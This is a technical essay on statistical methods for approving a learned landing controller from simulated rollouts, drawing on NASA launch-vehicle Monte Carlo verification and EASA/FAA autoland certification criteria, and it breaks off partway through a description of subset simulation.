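Jiang and Yang's rule makes almost the same decisions as a conventional lower-confidence-bound rule. They present it as different because $q$ directly measures the probability that the controller meets the target. They are right about what $q$ means, since the classical 5% is not a probability about whether the controller is good. But in their work on factory parts two months earlier, they treated the 95% confidence-bound rule and the probability rule as equivalent under a normal approximation.

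More generally, for a fixed number of rollouts, $q$ rises with each additional safe landing, so a threshold on $q$ is always a threshold on the number of safe landings. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) uses this fact to choose a Bayesian threshold that exactly reproduces a one-sided classical test, whatever the analysis prior.

The guarantees differ for controllers near the target. Thulin distinguishes methods that keep their error rate within the stated limit at every possible success probability from methods that do so on average, typically over a uniform distribution of success probabilities. The Clopper–Pearson bound is in the first group, and he notes that some regulators insist on such exact methods because of this guarantee. An approver who worries that many candidates have success probabilities just below 0.95 has the same reason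 to prefer the Clopper–Pearson bound.

### How much depends on the prior

The uniform prior assigns the same probability to a success rate between 0.10 and 0.15 as to one between 0.95 and 1, so $q$ starts at only 0.05. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and so gives a 14% chance of meeting the target before any test.

The Jeffreys prior, like the study's prior, contains no information about landing. If the study used it and changed nothing else, the rule would approve a controller after about 38 safe landings with no failures, or about 77 rollouts with one failure. A controller with a safe-landing probability of exactly 0.95 would have an 18% chance of approval instead of 8%, and one at 0.93 would have a 7% chance instead of 2%.

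Statisticians disagree about which of the two priors to use. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) recounts that Seymour Geisser favoured the uniform prior because the Jeffreys prior depends on how the experiment was run and not just on its results, while John Copas objected that intervals based on a uniform prior need not have good error rates in repeated use. The choice would hardly matter with thousands of rollouts, but it determines when a controller passes if the limit is 100 and there are almost no failures.

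### Starting from a partial belief

*Conservative Bayesian inference* does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this controller fails no more than once in a hundred landings". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after the test, and reports that result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars, including tests with some failures. Their assessor supplies the failure rate $\epsilon$ that the engineers aimed for, the confidence $\theta$ that they achieved it, and a floor below which no real vehicle's failure rate could go. If the test has no failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. With probability $\theta$ the failure rate is exactly $\epsilon$,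 and otherwise it is just above the highest acceptable rate, $1-p_0$, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The confidence that the system meets the target is then at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,p_0^{\,n}}.$$

Applied to the landing target, suppose the engineers aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and hardware faults alone would cause 1 in 1,000. The formula, and its counterpart for a test with one failure, give these numbers of rollouts to reach 95% confidence in a success probability of at least 0.95:

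| Confidence before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 | Rollouts with no unsafe landing | Rollouts with one unsafe landing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 182 |
| 50% | 72 | 138 |
| 90% | 19 | 94 |
| *Uniform prior, for comparison* | *58* | *92* |

An assessor with strong grounds for confidence can therefore approve a controller sooner than under the uniform prior, while one without them must test for longer. A single failure adds 75 rollouts to the number the confident assessor needs. Under the worst prior in this case, a good controller would be as good as the hardware permits and would almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence against the controller being good.

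For cars, Zhao and colleagues compared their conservative method with the classical calculation used in a RAND Corporation study. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

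Starting with 90% confidence is a very strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues would justify it with evidence from outside the road test, such as a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car. A neural network alone offers little evidence of that kind. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the engineering goal, so no number of safe landings would establish a success probability above 0.99 in the example.

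An assessor who lacks strong evidence may need a very large number of trials. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many uses a safety system must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, the answer was 4,602. When the assessor kept only the probabilities which that prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, the answer rose to 46,861. Most of the apparent strength of the shorter test came from the detailed shape of the prior, which nobody had argued for. They also warn that small departures from independence between trials can change such results significantly.

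Conservative methods can also support a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work in which a vehicle begins with limited operation and is allowed more as its failure-free record grows. The assessor claims only that the next short period will be safe. A drone developer could do the same, starting over an empty field where an early crash would hurt nobody.

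### Checking after every rollout

A controller with a true success rate of exactly 0.95 has a 5.1% chance of passing at the 58th rollout. The second opportunity, at the 92nd, adds 2.7 percentage points, bringing the total to about 8%. Every further opportunity raises the total, because a borderline controller has to pass only once to be approved.

If Jiang and Yang raised the limit from 100 rollouts to 200 and changed nothing else, the rule could also approve a controller with two failures at rollout 123, three at 152 or four at 180. A controller with a 0.99 chance of landing safely would then pass 97.5% of the time instead of 79%. But the pass rate for a controller with a 0.95 chance would rise to 12%, and with no limit it would climb towards one half. Raising the approval threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 would make approval harder. With the limit still at 100, a controller could pass only if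 its first 68 landings were all safe. A controller with a 0.95 chance of landing safely would pass 3% of the time, but one with a 0.99 chance would pass only half the time.

Abraham Wald devised a better method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester picks a success probability worth approving, say 0.98, and tracks how many times more likely the landing record is if the true probability is 0.98 than if it is 0.95. This ratio starts at 1. A safe landing multiplies it by $0.98/0.95$, or 1.032, and an unsafe one by $0.02/0.05$, or 0.4. The tester approves when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects when it falls to $1/20$.

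For a controller whose true success probability is 0.95, the average multiplier is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.98}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.02}{0.05} = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.$$

The ratio's average over many such controllers therefore stays at 1 however long testing continues. Because the ratio is never negative, it can reach 20 for at most one in twenty of these controllers, so the false-approval chance stays at or below 5% with no limit on the number of rollouts. However, a controller with no failures needs 97 safe landings for approval instead of 58, and each failure adds about 30 more. A controller that lands safely 98% of the time would need about 220 rollouts on average, which is manageable in simulation.

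*Confidence sequences* serve the same purpose without requiring the tester to pick a value such as 0.98. The tester recalculates an interval after every rollout, and the chance that it *ever* excludes the true success probability is at most 5%. The tester can stop at any time, for any reason, and approve if the whole interval lies above the target. A simple version averages Wald's ratio over all possible success probabilities instead of using one. It needs 158 safe landings without a failure to approve a controller, and versions that put more weight on values above the target need fewer.

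Bayesian methods can have a similar guarantee. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) shows that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$ if testers approve only when the Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data, reaches $1/\alpha$. Under Jiang and Yang's rule, moving $q$ from 0.05 to 0.95 takes a Bayes factor of 361, which should keep the average false-approval rate below 0.3%. With a uniform prior, that average covers all controllers below the target, and most of them crash often. The limit doesn't apply to each controller individually, and one at 0.949 has about a 7% chance of passing.

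The same work finds that in a test with a fixed maximum length, the best stopping thresholds generally change as the data accumulate. Jiang and Yang keep theirs at 0.95 and 0.05 throughout.

### Picking the best of several checkpoints

Testing several checkpoints raises the chance of a false approval under Jiang and Yang's posterior rule too. If twelve checkpoints each had a success probability of 0.93, the posterior rule would approve at least one 22% of the time, and the pass-rate rule would do so 88% of the time. The best of the twelve would typically have about 97 safe landings in 100, which would look convincing to anyone who did not know about the other eleven. If all twelve were just short of 0.95, the posterior rule would approve at least one 62% of the time.

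Most of the study's twelve checkpoints were far below the target. If their reported rates were their true success probabilities, the rule had about a 5% chance of approving at least one of the ten with rates below 95%. Nearly all of that chance comes from PPO-7M. SAC-2M's approval is therefore unlikely to be just a result of testing twelve checkpoints, though a developer who saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps near the end of training could not assume the same.

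Besides retesting the winner on fresh rollouts, a developer can divide the 5% error chance among the twelve candidates, so that each needs 107 safe landings without a failure instead of 59. The developer can also use the other checkpoints to inform the prior. If most controllers from a training run land safely 80% to 90% of the time, one that scores 97% probably scored that high partly by luck, and a *hierarchical* model would lower the estimate of its success rate. Jiang and Yang mention such a model as future work.

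Developers may also want to reuse an earlier version's record after retraining. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing this would require for a car whose old version had driven the 69 million death-free miles described above. If the assessor were certain that the new version was no less safe, the new version would need no further testing. With 99% confidence it would need 19 million more miles, and with 80% confidence 170 million, far more than the old version needed. Retrained landing controllers give little reason for such confidence. The reported success rate of Jiang and Yang's PPO controller fell between consecutive checkpoints three times out of nine.

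## Launch vehicles: NASA's limit on the risk of a wrong pass

NASA also judges launch vehicles by *Monte Carlo simulation*, running thousands of simulated flights, each with randomly drawn winds, engine behaviour and other uncertain quantities. In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard (2010) describe the typical form of a NASA requirement. It names a condition, such as delivering a given mass to a given orbit, and simulation must show that the condition holds in at least a stated percentage of cases, "with 10% consumer risk".

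### Consumer risk and producer risk

*Consumer risk* and *producer risk* are terms from *acceptance sampling*, in which a buyer inspects a sample of goods and accepts or returns the whole batch. Consumer risk is the chance that a finite test passes a design that does not meet the requirement, and producer risk is the chance that it rejects a design that does. Engineers calculate consumer risk for a design right at the limit of the requirement, because worse designs pass less often.

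Jiang and Yang's posterior rule has a consumer risk of about 8%, since that is how often it approves a controller with a success probability of exactly 0.95. The simpler rule of approving any controller with a pass rate above 95% has a consumer risk of 44%, far above what NASA typically allows.

Hanson and Beard point out that without the clause, a team could run very few simulations and declare success. A requirement of 99.865% success allows about one failure in 741 flights. A rocket that fails once in 100 flights is more than seven times worse than that, but it has a 90% chance of completing ten simulated flights without a failure. Repeating the ten flights with new random numbers might expose the problem, but the requirement would not oblige the team to do so. NASA's *Specifying Confidence Levels For Requirements Verified By Analysis* (2012), a lesson from the Constellation programme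 to return astronauts to the Moon, likewise recommends that such requirements include a confidence level.

### 1,705 simulated flights without a failure

The figure of 99.865% is the share of a bell curve that lies below three standard deviations above its mean. If the test allows no failures, the formula for failure-free rollouts gives the number of flights needed for a 10% consumer risk:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.10}{\ln 0.99865} = 1{,}704.5.$$

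The rocket therefore needs 1,705 simulated flights without a failure. A rocket that fails once in 100 flights would have less than a one-in-20-million chance of passing.

A test can also allow some failures if it includes more flights. If $p_A$ is the highest acceptable failure probability, here 0.00135, a plan that allows $k$ failures in $N$ flights must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p_A^{\,j}\,(1-p_A)^{N-j} \le 0.10.$$

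This is the Clopper–Pearson test with an error chance of 10% instead of 5%. Hanson and Beard used it to calculate the first two columns below. The last column, which follows from the same binomial formula, is for a design that fails half as often as the requirement allows.

| Simulated flights | Failures allowed | Highest failure rate that passes | Chance that the better design passes |
|---|---|---|---|
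| 1,705 | 0 | 0 | 32% |
| 2,880 | 1 | 0.035% | 42% |
| 3,941 | 2 | 0.051% | 50% |
| 11,410 | 10 | 0.088% | 84% |

The failure rate in the simulations has to be well below the 0.135% limit. In 11,410 simulated flights, at most 10 can fail, even though 15 failures would still be under the limit.

A good design can easily fail the shortest test. To have a 90% chance of passing, a rocket must succeed in 99.994% of flights, or fail only about once in 16,000. Hanson and Beard say that engineers typically over-design the vehicle to keep consumer risk low, and that running more simulations reduces this over-design.

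A plan can limit both risks if the buyer and the builder each name a failure rate. In Hanson and Beard's example, the buyer will accept no more than 0.25%, and the builder wants designs at 0.125% to pass. Limiting both risks to 10% takes 7,579 flights, with up to 13 failures allowed. Protecting only the buyer would take 920 flights without a failure, but a design at 0.125% would then pass only 32% of the time.

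### Using measured values

Many requirements concern a measurement. For example, an engineer designing the rocket's structure needs a value for peak aerodynamic pressure that no more than 0.135% of flights will exceed. The engineer can get this value from the same numbers of flights by using *order statistics*, the study of sample values sorted by size.

Each simulated flight has a 99.865% chance of staying below the true 99.865th percentile, so there is a 10% chance that all 1,705 do. An engineer who designs for the highest pressure in the sample therefore has a 90% chance of designing for at least the true percentile. The second-highest pressure gives the same protection with 2,880 flights, and the third-highest with 3,941. For a sample of 2,000, Hanson and Beard use a value about three-quarters of the way from the second-highest to the highest. They warn that a spreadsheet's percentile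 function will usually give too low a value.

Counting failures works for any distribution, but it ignores most of the information in the sample. Johnson and White (2012), in *Probabilistic Requirements (Partial) Verification Methods Best Practices Improvement*, tested plans that use the measured values instead. In their test case, a plan had to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, with a producer risk of 20% and a consumer risk of 10%. Counting failures took 777 samples. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the standard formula gives about 90, even when the spread must be estimated from the sample. Johnson and White found that measured-value plans generally needed fewer samples for similar protection, though some heavily skewed distributions required far more.

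Landing data may not suit these plans. A learned controller's touchdown speeds could form one cluster of soft landings and another of crashes, and a curve fitted mainly to the soft landings would not show how often crashes happen. Counting unsafe landings avoids that problem, and extra rollouts usually take little compute.

### What a pass means for one design

Consumer risk, like the error chance in the failure-free formula, limits how often bad designs pass. It does not limit the share of approved designs that are bad. Suppose a manufacturer submits 100 designs that each fail, on average, once in 700 flights, slightly more often than the requirement allows. About nine of them will complete 1,705 simulated flights without a failure and be approved. The consumer risk is below 10%, as required, but none of the approved designs is reliable enough.

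A posterior probability describes the design that passed. With Jiang and Yang's uniform prior, 1,705 flights without a failure give a 90.02% probability that the design meets the requirement. The match with "90% confidence" comes from the choice of prior. An engineer who knew that none of the manufacturer's other designs met the requirement would put the probability much lower.

Hanson and Beard describe consumer risk in two different ways. In their introduction, they equate a 10% consumer risk with 90% confidence that a design which passes the analysis satisfies the requirement. Read literally, that is a probability about a design that has passed. When they derive the numbers, however, they explain that the failure probability has one exact, unknown value and no probability distribution. Their calculations follow this second view, so they support only the claim about how often a bad design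 would pass.

### Unknowns that vary and unknowns that stay fixed

All these calculations assume that the simulation draws its uncertain quantities correctly. Hanson and Beard warn that "otherwise we are just playing with incorrect statistics". They distinguish quantities that change randomly from flight to flight, such as gusts, from those that have a single value that nobody knows yet, such as the thrust of an engine still to be built. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatory* and the second *epistemic*.

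Drawing a new gust for every simulated flight is correct, because real gusts change too. If the simulator also draws a new engine each time, it calculates an average over all the rockets that the factory might build. Suppose 19 out of 20 rockets have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and the twentieth has a weak engine that raises it to 1 in 50. The average failure probability is

$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.0011,$$

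or 0.11%, which meets the 0.135% limit. But anyone who flies on the twentieth rocket faces a 2% chance of failure, about 18 times the average. Simulating more flights would only make the design more certain to pass.

Hanson and Beard's solution is to build separate models of unusually bad vehicles and make each one meet the requirements. For Ares I, the crew rocket planned under Constellation, engineers used a heavy, slow model and a light, fast one. The heavy model had to carry the required payload in the coldest month, and the light one had to withstand the higher loads and heating of a summer launch, when the solid propellant burns fastest. Another model combined a slow first stage with a fast upper stage, and two more represented vehicles that would run low on oxygen or hydrogen.

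A bad vehicle does not need every property at its worst value. Engineers first estimate how much each uncertain property $x_i$ changes the result $z$, such as payload. They then combine the effects, assuming that they are independent:

$$\sigma_z = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\,\sigma_i\right)^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of each property. Suppose that one standard deviation of burn rate costs 300 kg of payload and one of dry mass costs 400 kg. The combined figure is 500 kg. Hanson and Beard use 2.782 standard deviations for a 99.73% case, so the heavy model should carry 1,391 kg less than normal. Many combinations would do that, and the engineers choose the likeliest. If both properties follow bell curves, it has a burn rate 1.67 standard deviations low and a dry mass 2.23 high. Setting both to 2.782 would cost 1,947 kg and represent a much less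 likely rocket.

The engineers then run the Monte Carlo simulation on each model, randomly sampling only the quantities that will still be unknown on launch day. This separates the probabilities that an assembled rocket will be usable, that the weather will allow a launch, and that the rocket will reach orbit once launched. Hanson and Beard expect that the probability of reaching orbit will have to be the highest, because by then the team can no longer decide to stay on the ground.

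NASA also used this method for its next large rocket, the Space Launch System. *The Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Space Launch System Vehicle Design* (Stein, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) describes building the set of vehicle models from only 140 simulations for the first version and about 350 for the second.

Hanson and Beard make an exception for fixed unknowns that mainly affect steering, such as how strongly the air pitches the rocket or how its fuel sloshes. They leave these in the random draws because the control system has to cope with many combinations, and a separate model for each combination would require too many runs. They also recommend testing each unknown individually to find any that the vehicle is highly sensitive to, because the design must still work if that unknown has an unfavorable value. These individual tests are especially relevant to a landing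 controller, whose work is mostly steering.

### A fixed error in a landing simulation

Suppose a lander's engine gives somewhat more or less thrust than the controller commands, and this error stays the same for the life of the engine. For each rollout, the simulator draws one of five errors with equal probability. The success probabilities in this example are invented.

| Thrust error | Success probability |
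|---|---|
| −10% | 0.84 |
| −5% | 0.98 |
| None | 0.995 |
| +5% | 0.995 |
| +10% | 0.99 |
| **Average** | **0.96** |

The average is above the 0.95 safety target, so with enough rollouts the controller would very probably pass a consumer-risk test, and its posterior approval probability would approach 1. But a real lander has only one of these engines. If it has the weakest, about one landing in six will be unsafe, and the chance of ten safe landings in a row is 17%, compared with 66% when calculated from the average.

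Testing each thrust error separately would reveal the problem. The earlier plan, which allows up to 16 unsafe landings in 500 rollouts, would almost certainly reject the controller with the weakest engine, because about 80 of those landings would be unsafe. With each of the other four engines, the controller would pass at least 97% of the time. Testing all five would take 2,500 rollouts. The developer could then retrain the controller, or measure each engine on a test stand and use only those whose thrust is within the range that passed.

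In Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket simulation, the overall pass rate mixes results for different rockets if the command delay is a fixed property of each rocket's valves. The pass rate at the longest delay was 88.27%, so a rocket with slow valves could fail more than one landing in nine. Bad weather may account for some of those failures. Running a separate set of rollouts for each delay, with the same weather in every set, would show how many.

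Choosing extreme cases is harder for a learned controller than for payload. Engineers know that a heavier rocket carries less, but a neural network might land safely at both ends of a range and fail somewhere in the middle. Stein and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their first set of vehicle models fit poorly because most of the test points were at the edges of the range and too few were in the interior. For the second set, they spread the points throughout the range. Landing tests should also cover the whole range, with more rollouts wherever the success rate drops.

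### Which NASA guidance is current

The current standard is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). It is mandatory only where a programme or other NASA directive requires it, though NASA highly recommends it for simulations that support critical decisions. It specifies what teams must do and report but lets them choose the methods, so a team still needs a requirement that states the success percentage and consumer risk.

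NASA (2026) approved the current handbook for applying that standard in February, replacing a 2019 version. The handbook keeps the distinction between varying and fixed unknowns. It cautions engineers against assuming that an uncertainty is random variation, which is usually easier to analyse, because misclassifying it can produce very misleading results. Results from a simulation run outside its permitted limits must carry a visible warning.

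The new edition also adds guidance on artificial intelligence, mainly for models that generate or help generate simulation results. For example, a team might replace a slow physics calculation with a neural network. NASA advises training such a network on both normal and abnormal conditions and checking it on data not used in its training. It also warns that a network trained on data that are "too clean" may perform poorly on noisy measurements from the real system.

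## Automatic landing systems: simulation checked by real landings

Many airliners can land without the pilot touching the controls, which lets them operate in thick fog. An automatic landing system, or autoland, follows a radio or satellite guidance signal down to the runway. Just before touchdown it raises the nose to slow the descent (the *flare*) and lines the aircraft up with the runway. Engineers write its control rules, so it is not a learned controller, but the manufacturer still has to show that bad landings will be extremely rare. No flight-test programme is long enough to show this by counting bad landings, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has manufacturers estimate the risk in simulation, then make real landings to check the simulator.

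### How rare a bad touchdown must be

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) limits where and how an aircraft may touch down. The rule requires only that exceeding a limit be "improbable". The accompanying guidance gives acceptable probabilities, which can vary if an aircraft's characteristics justify it.

| Event at touchdown | Allowed average risk | Allowed limit risk |
|---|---|---|
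| Less than 60 m beyond the runway threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 823 m beyond the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not applicable |
| More than 914 m beyond the threshold | Not applicable | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line of a 45 m wide runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load on the structure above its design limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
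| Wingtip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

*The threshold is the start of the part of the runway used for landing.*

The simulation has to vary at least the flap settings, centre of gravity, landing weight, wind, turbulence, wind shear, guidance signals and equipment tolerances. EASA publishes acceptable models of wind and guidance errors, which makes it harder for an applicant to pass by assuming mild weather.

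This rule comes from EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), which also requires automatic landings to be at least as safe as manual ones. A manufacturer cannot lower the calculated risk by including landings that pilots make by hand. If crews used autoland for one landing in a hundred, and it exceeded a limit once in 10,000 automatic landings, the system would fail even though the rate across all landings would be only one in a million.

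### Average risk and limit risk

*Average risk* is the failure probability when all conditions vary as expected. *Limit risk* is the failure probability when one condition stays at its worst value while the others vary as expected.

Suppose a controller lands safely 99% of the time in calm air and 70% of the time in gusts. If 10% of the trials are gusty, its overall success probability is

$$0.90 \times 0.99 + 0.10 \times 0.70 = 0.961.$$

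If 30% are gusty, it is

$$0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.903.$$

An approver with a safety target of 0.95 would accept this controller at the calmer site, where the average risk is 3.9%, and reject it at the windier one, where the average risk is 9.7%. The limit risk in gusts is 30% at both sites. A separate cap on the limit risk would reveal this weakness however rarely the simulator produced gusts.

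The two limits also catch different problems at the probabilities EASA uses. Suppose an autoland system exceeds a touchdown limit once in 1,000 landings at the aircraft's least favorable weight, and only one landing in 10,000 takes place at that weight. This adds one in ten million to the average risk, so the system could easily pass on average, but its limit risk would be 100 times the allowed value. For wind, EASA adjusts the average figure according to how often airports report such winds, instead of using the fixed figures in the limit column.

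EASA also allows a manufacturer to use limit risk as the criterion when checking performance at a specific runway, because the average figures cover all the runways where an aircraft might land, while the shape of the ground at any one runway hardly changes from day to day. Ground shape matters because many systems time the flare with a radio altimeter, which measures the height above whatever is directly below. One of EASA's examples is a runway behind a 6 m sea wall, where the measured height suddenly falls by 6 m as the aircraft crosses the wall.

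All these figures are far stricter than the 0.95 target in the 2026 landing study, which allows a 5% chance of an unsafe landing. That is 50,000 times one in a million. Jiang and Yang applied their target to all their touchdown conditions together, so a fairer comparison is with the sum of EASA's average figures, which is about four in a million. The 5% is about 12,000 times that sum. However, their target was only illustrative, not a proposal for passenger aircraft. An airliner can also exceed an EASA limit without crashing. For example, one that touches down 59 m beyond the threshold has landed too early under the rule, but it is on the runway.

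Anyone who adds a limit-risk test to a 0.95 success target will need to choose the limit separately. EASA's fixed limit figures are ten times its average ones, but applying that ratio to a 5% failure rate would allow a controller to fail half its landings in the worst conditions. Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket would pass that test, even though it failed 32% of its landings in the strongest winds.

### What the real landings are for

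Manufacturers have typically made about 100 real landings to support an autoland approval. That is too few to show that a risk is as low as one in a million. A system that exceeded a limit once in 1,000 landings, a thousand times too often, would still have a 90% chance of completing 100 landings without exceeding it. Manufacturers therefore have to estimate the probability from simulation, and they use the real landings to help check whether the simulator is accurate enough.

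The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (AC 20-191) describes how to make this check. The test aircraft records its height, sink rate, airspeed, control-surface positions and other quantities throughout the landing. Engineers compare these *time histories* with the simulator's results for corresponding conditions. If the real aircraft sinks faster near the ground than the simulated one, the curves will differ even if both land safely. Engineers can therefore check the simulator against thousands of measurements from each landing, not only against whether the landing was safe.

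The flight tests should also include the strongest steady wind used in the simulation. That wind may not arrive during the test campaign, so EASA can accept the simulator after at least four landings at 80% or more of the limit. For a crosswind limit of 15 knots, this means at least 12 knots. Four safe landings alone would be weak evidence, since a controller that succeeds 70% of the time in gusts has a 24% chance of making four in a row. EASA therefore also looks for:

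- spare control authority in the four landings, meaning that the controls had not nearly reached their maximum effect;
- a satisfactory match between the flights and the simulation;
- aircraft weights and centres of gravity close to the least favourable ones;
- some remaining margin when the simulator runs at the full wind limit.

The FAA accepts the same minimum of four landings if the manufacturer has made its best effort to reach the full wind. It also uses the same average risk limits as EASA. It applies the looser value of one in 100,000 to errors caused by undetected faults in satellite guidance. The manufacturer has to assume that the fault has occurred and cannot multiply the result by the fault's small probability. The other conditions vary as expected, much as in a limit-risk test. AC 20-191 is not legally binding, and manufacturers can use equivalent EASA criteria where the two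 agencies have agreed on them.

Both agencies also set out tests for *head-up guidance*, in which a pilot lands by following symbols projected in front of the windscreen. A person cannot fly millions of simulated landings, so the numbers are much smaller. EASA expects at least 500 simulated landings and 100 real ones for the most demanding low-visibility operations, with at least ten pilots taking part. The FAA gives typical minimums of 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. EASA has found the limit-risk test unsuitable for these systems. If wind is the most critical factor, it accepts ten simulated approaches in limiting winds from each of eight compass directions, with no more than 20% failing. Tests of a learned controller need not be this small, because a computer can run it as often as the simulator allows.

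### How far simulation can go beyond the flights

Landing at a high-altitude airport is harder partly because the air is thinner. At 8,000 feet, an aircraft has to fly about 13% faster than at sea level to get the same lift. Manufacturers can use simulation to extend their flight results to higher airports, but the higher the test airport, the smaller the extension they are allowed.

| Elevation of the real landings | Highest elevation that simulation can support |
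|---|---|
| Sea level | 5,500 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 7,000 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 8,000 ft |
| 9,000 ft | 10,000 ft |
| 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft |

These figures fit a simple formula. If $h$ is the elevation of the real landings, simulation can support an elevation of up to

$$h + \frac{11{,}000 - h}{2}.$$

At 11,000 feet or above, simulation earns no credit, and the manufacturer has to land at the elevation it wants approved.

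The method typically takes 10 to 15 real landings at the test elevation. If cold or high-pressure weather makes the air denser than usual for that elevation, the test is easier, so EASA counts the landings as if they had taken place at a lower elevation. The simulations then cover temperatures up to 40°C above standard, low air pressure, and headwinds, crosswinds and tailwinds. The FAA uses the same elevation figures. In these tests, it lets a manufacturer disregard a landing outside the touchdown limits only if data show that abnormal circumstances unrelated to the system caused it. The manufacturer must then repeat the landing successfully.

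A developer could extend the tested range of a learned controller in a similar way, but extending it as far would not necessarily be safe. Air density changes smoothly with height, and engineers know how it affects an aircraft, but a neural network's response to unfamiliar speeds may be much less predictable.

### From test conditions to operating limits

Approval lets an airline use autoland only in certain conditions. EASA requires the flight manual, which tells crews how they may operate the aircraft, to include the limits established for wind, weight, flap setting and the other tested variables. The manual must also cover the runway's elevation and slope, the ground before the runway, and the type of guidance equipment on which the manufacturer based its tests.

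The FAA separates two kinds of wind information in the manual. The limitations section gives the wind values used in the statistical analysis, which may apply when crews use the system in low visibility. Another section lists the strongest winds met during flight tests as "Demonstrated Wind Component(s)". These are for information, and the FAA does not treat them as limits unless the system behaves unacceptably.

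EASA permits higher wind limits for autoland when the decision height, where the pilot decides whether to continue the landing, is at least 200 feet and the pilot can rely on the outside view to detect poor performance. The system must still work without that view in headwinds of at least 25 knots, crosswinds of 15 and tailwinds of 10.

Operating limits could make a learned controller usable even if it fails in some conditions. The controller in the earlier example would succeed with probability 0.99 if its operator flew it only in calm air. That restriction works only if the operator can tell in advance that the air will stay calm. Chowdhury and Joshi's controller also performed worse with long command delays, which operators can't learn about from a weather forecast, so the developer would have to measure the delay in each vehicle.

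### Estimating very small probabilities

Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes three million simulated landings without a failure. Measuring a risk of that size takes even more. *Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing* (Ouellette, 2025) gives a rule of thumb of about $10/P$ simulations for a probability $P$, or ten million for one in a million. On average, ten of those runs would fail, which leaves a standard error of about 32% of the estimate. At one second of computing time per landing, one processor would need 116 days. Engineers use several methods to reduce this work.

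**Fitted distributions.** Engineers can simulate a few hundred landings, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate how often more extreme landings would occur. Ouellette cites a 1983 analysis of Boeing 757 and 767 autoland systems that used an assumed distribution in this way. For example, if the touchdown distance follows a bell curve, one value in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, and another one in a million lies that far above it. To meet both average limits, the 763 m between them must cover at least 9.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be at most 80 m. Five hundred landings would be enough to estimate it to within about 3%.

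This works only if the curve is accurate for landings far more extreme than those observed. Ouellette warns that results from aircraft simulations often do not follow a bell curve or any other standard distribution.

**Importance sampling.** The simulator can produce dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, and the analyst then corrects for this. If $f(x)$ is the real probability density of conditions $x$ and $g(x)$ is the density used in the simulator, the estimated failure probability is

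$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\, I(x_i),$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if landing $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio $f/g$ gives less weight to conditions that the simulator produces too often.

Suppose strong gusts affect one real landing in 10,000, but the simulator includes them in half of its 1,000 landings. Each simulated landing with gusts then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. If five of these landings fail and no others do, the estimated risk of failure per real landing is $5 \times 0.0002/1{,}000$, or one in a million.

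Ouellette applied importance sampling to simulated take-offs and landings of the X-59, NASA's experimental quiet supersonic aircraft, which a pilot lands by hand. The landing simulations varied 130 uncertain quantities and drew more values from the extremes of their ranges. In three of 2,000 simulated landings, the aircraft landed fast with a strong tendency to pitch up and lifted off again after touchdown. Ouellette estimated the probability of this at about one in 100,000, but cautioned that the estimate was probably inaccurate because it rested on only three cases. The method gave reasonable estimates with a tenth to a half of the runs that ordinary simulation would have needed.

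The method relies on the analyst knowing roughly where failures occur. Ouellette assumed that extreme values would be the most critical, but warns that shifting the sampling too far towards them leaves too few samples near the edge of the failure region. The analysis can then seriously underestimate the risk.

**Subset simulation.** This method searches for dangerous conditions in stages. Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, used it on an autoland system for a small aircraft. To estimate how often the aircraft would bank too far at touchdown, the method works as follows:

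1. Simulate 500 landings under randomly drawn conditions, and record the largest bank angle in each while the aircraft is touching the ground.
2. Find the angle that only the worst 10% exceed. The chance of exceeding it is about 0.1.
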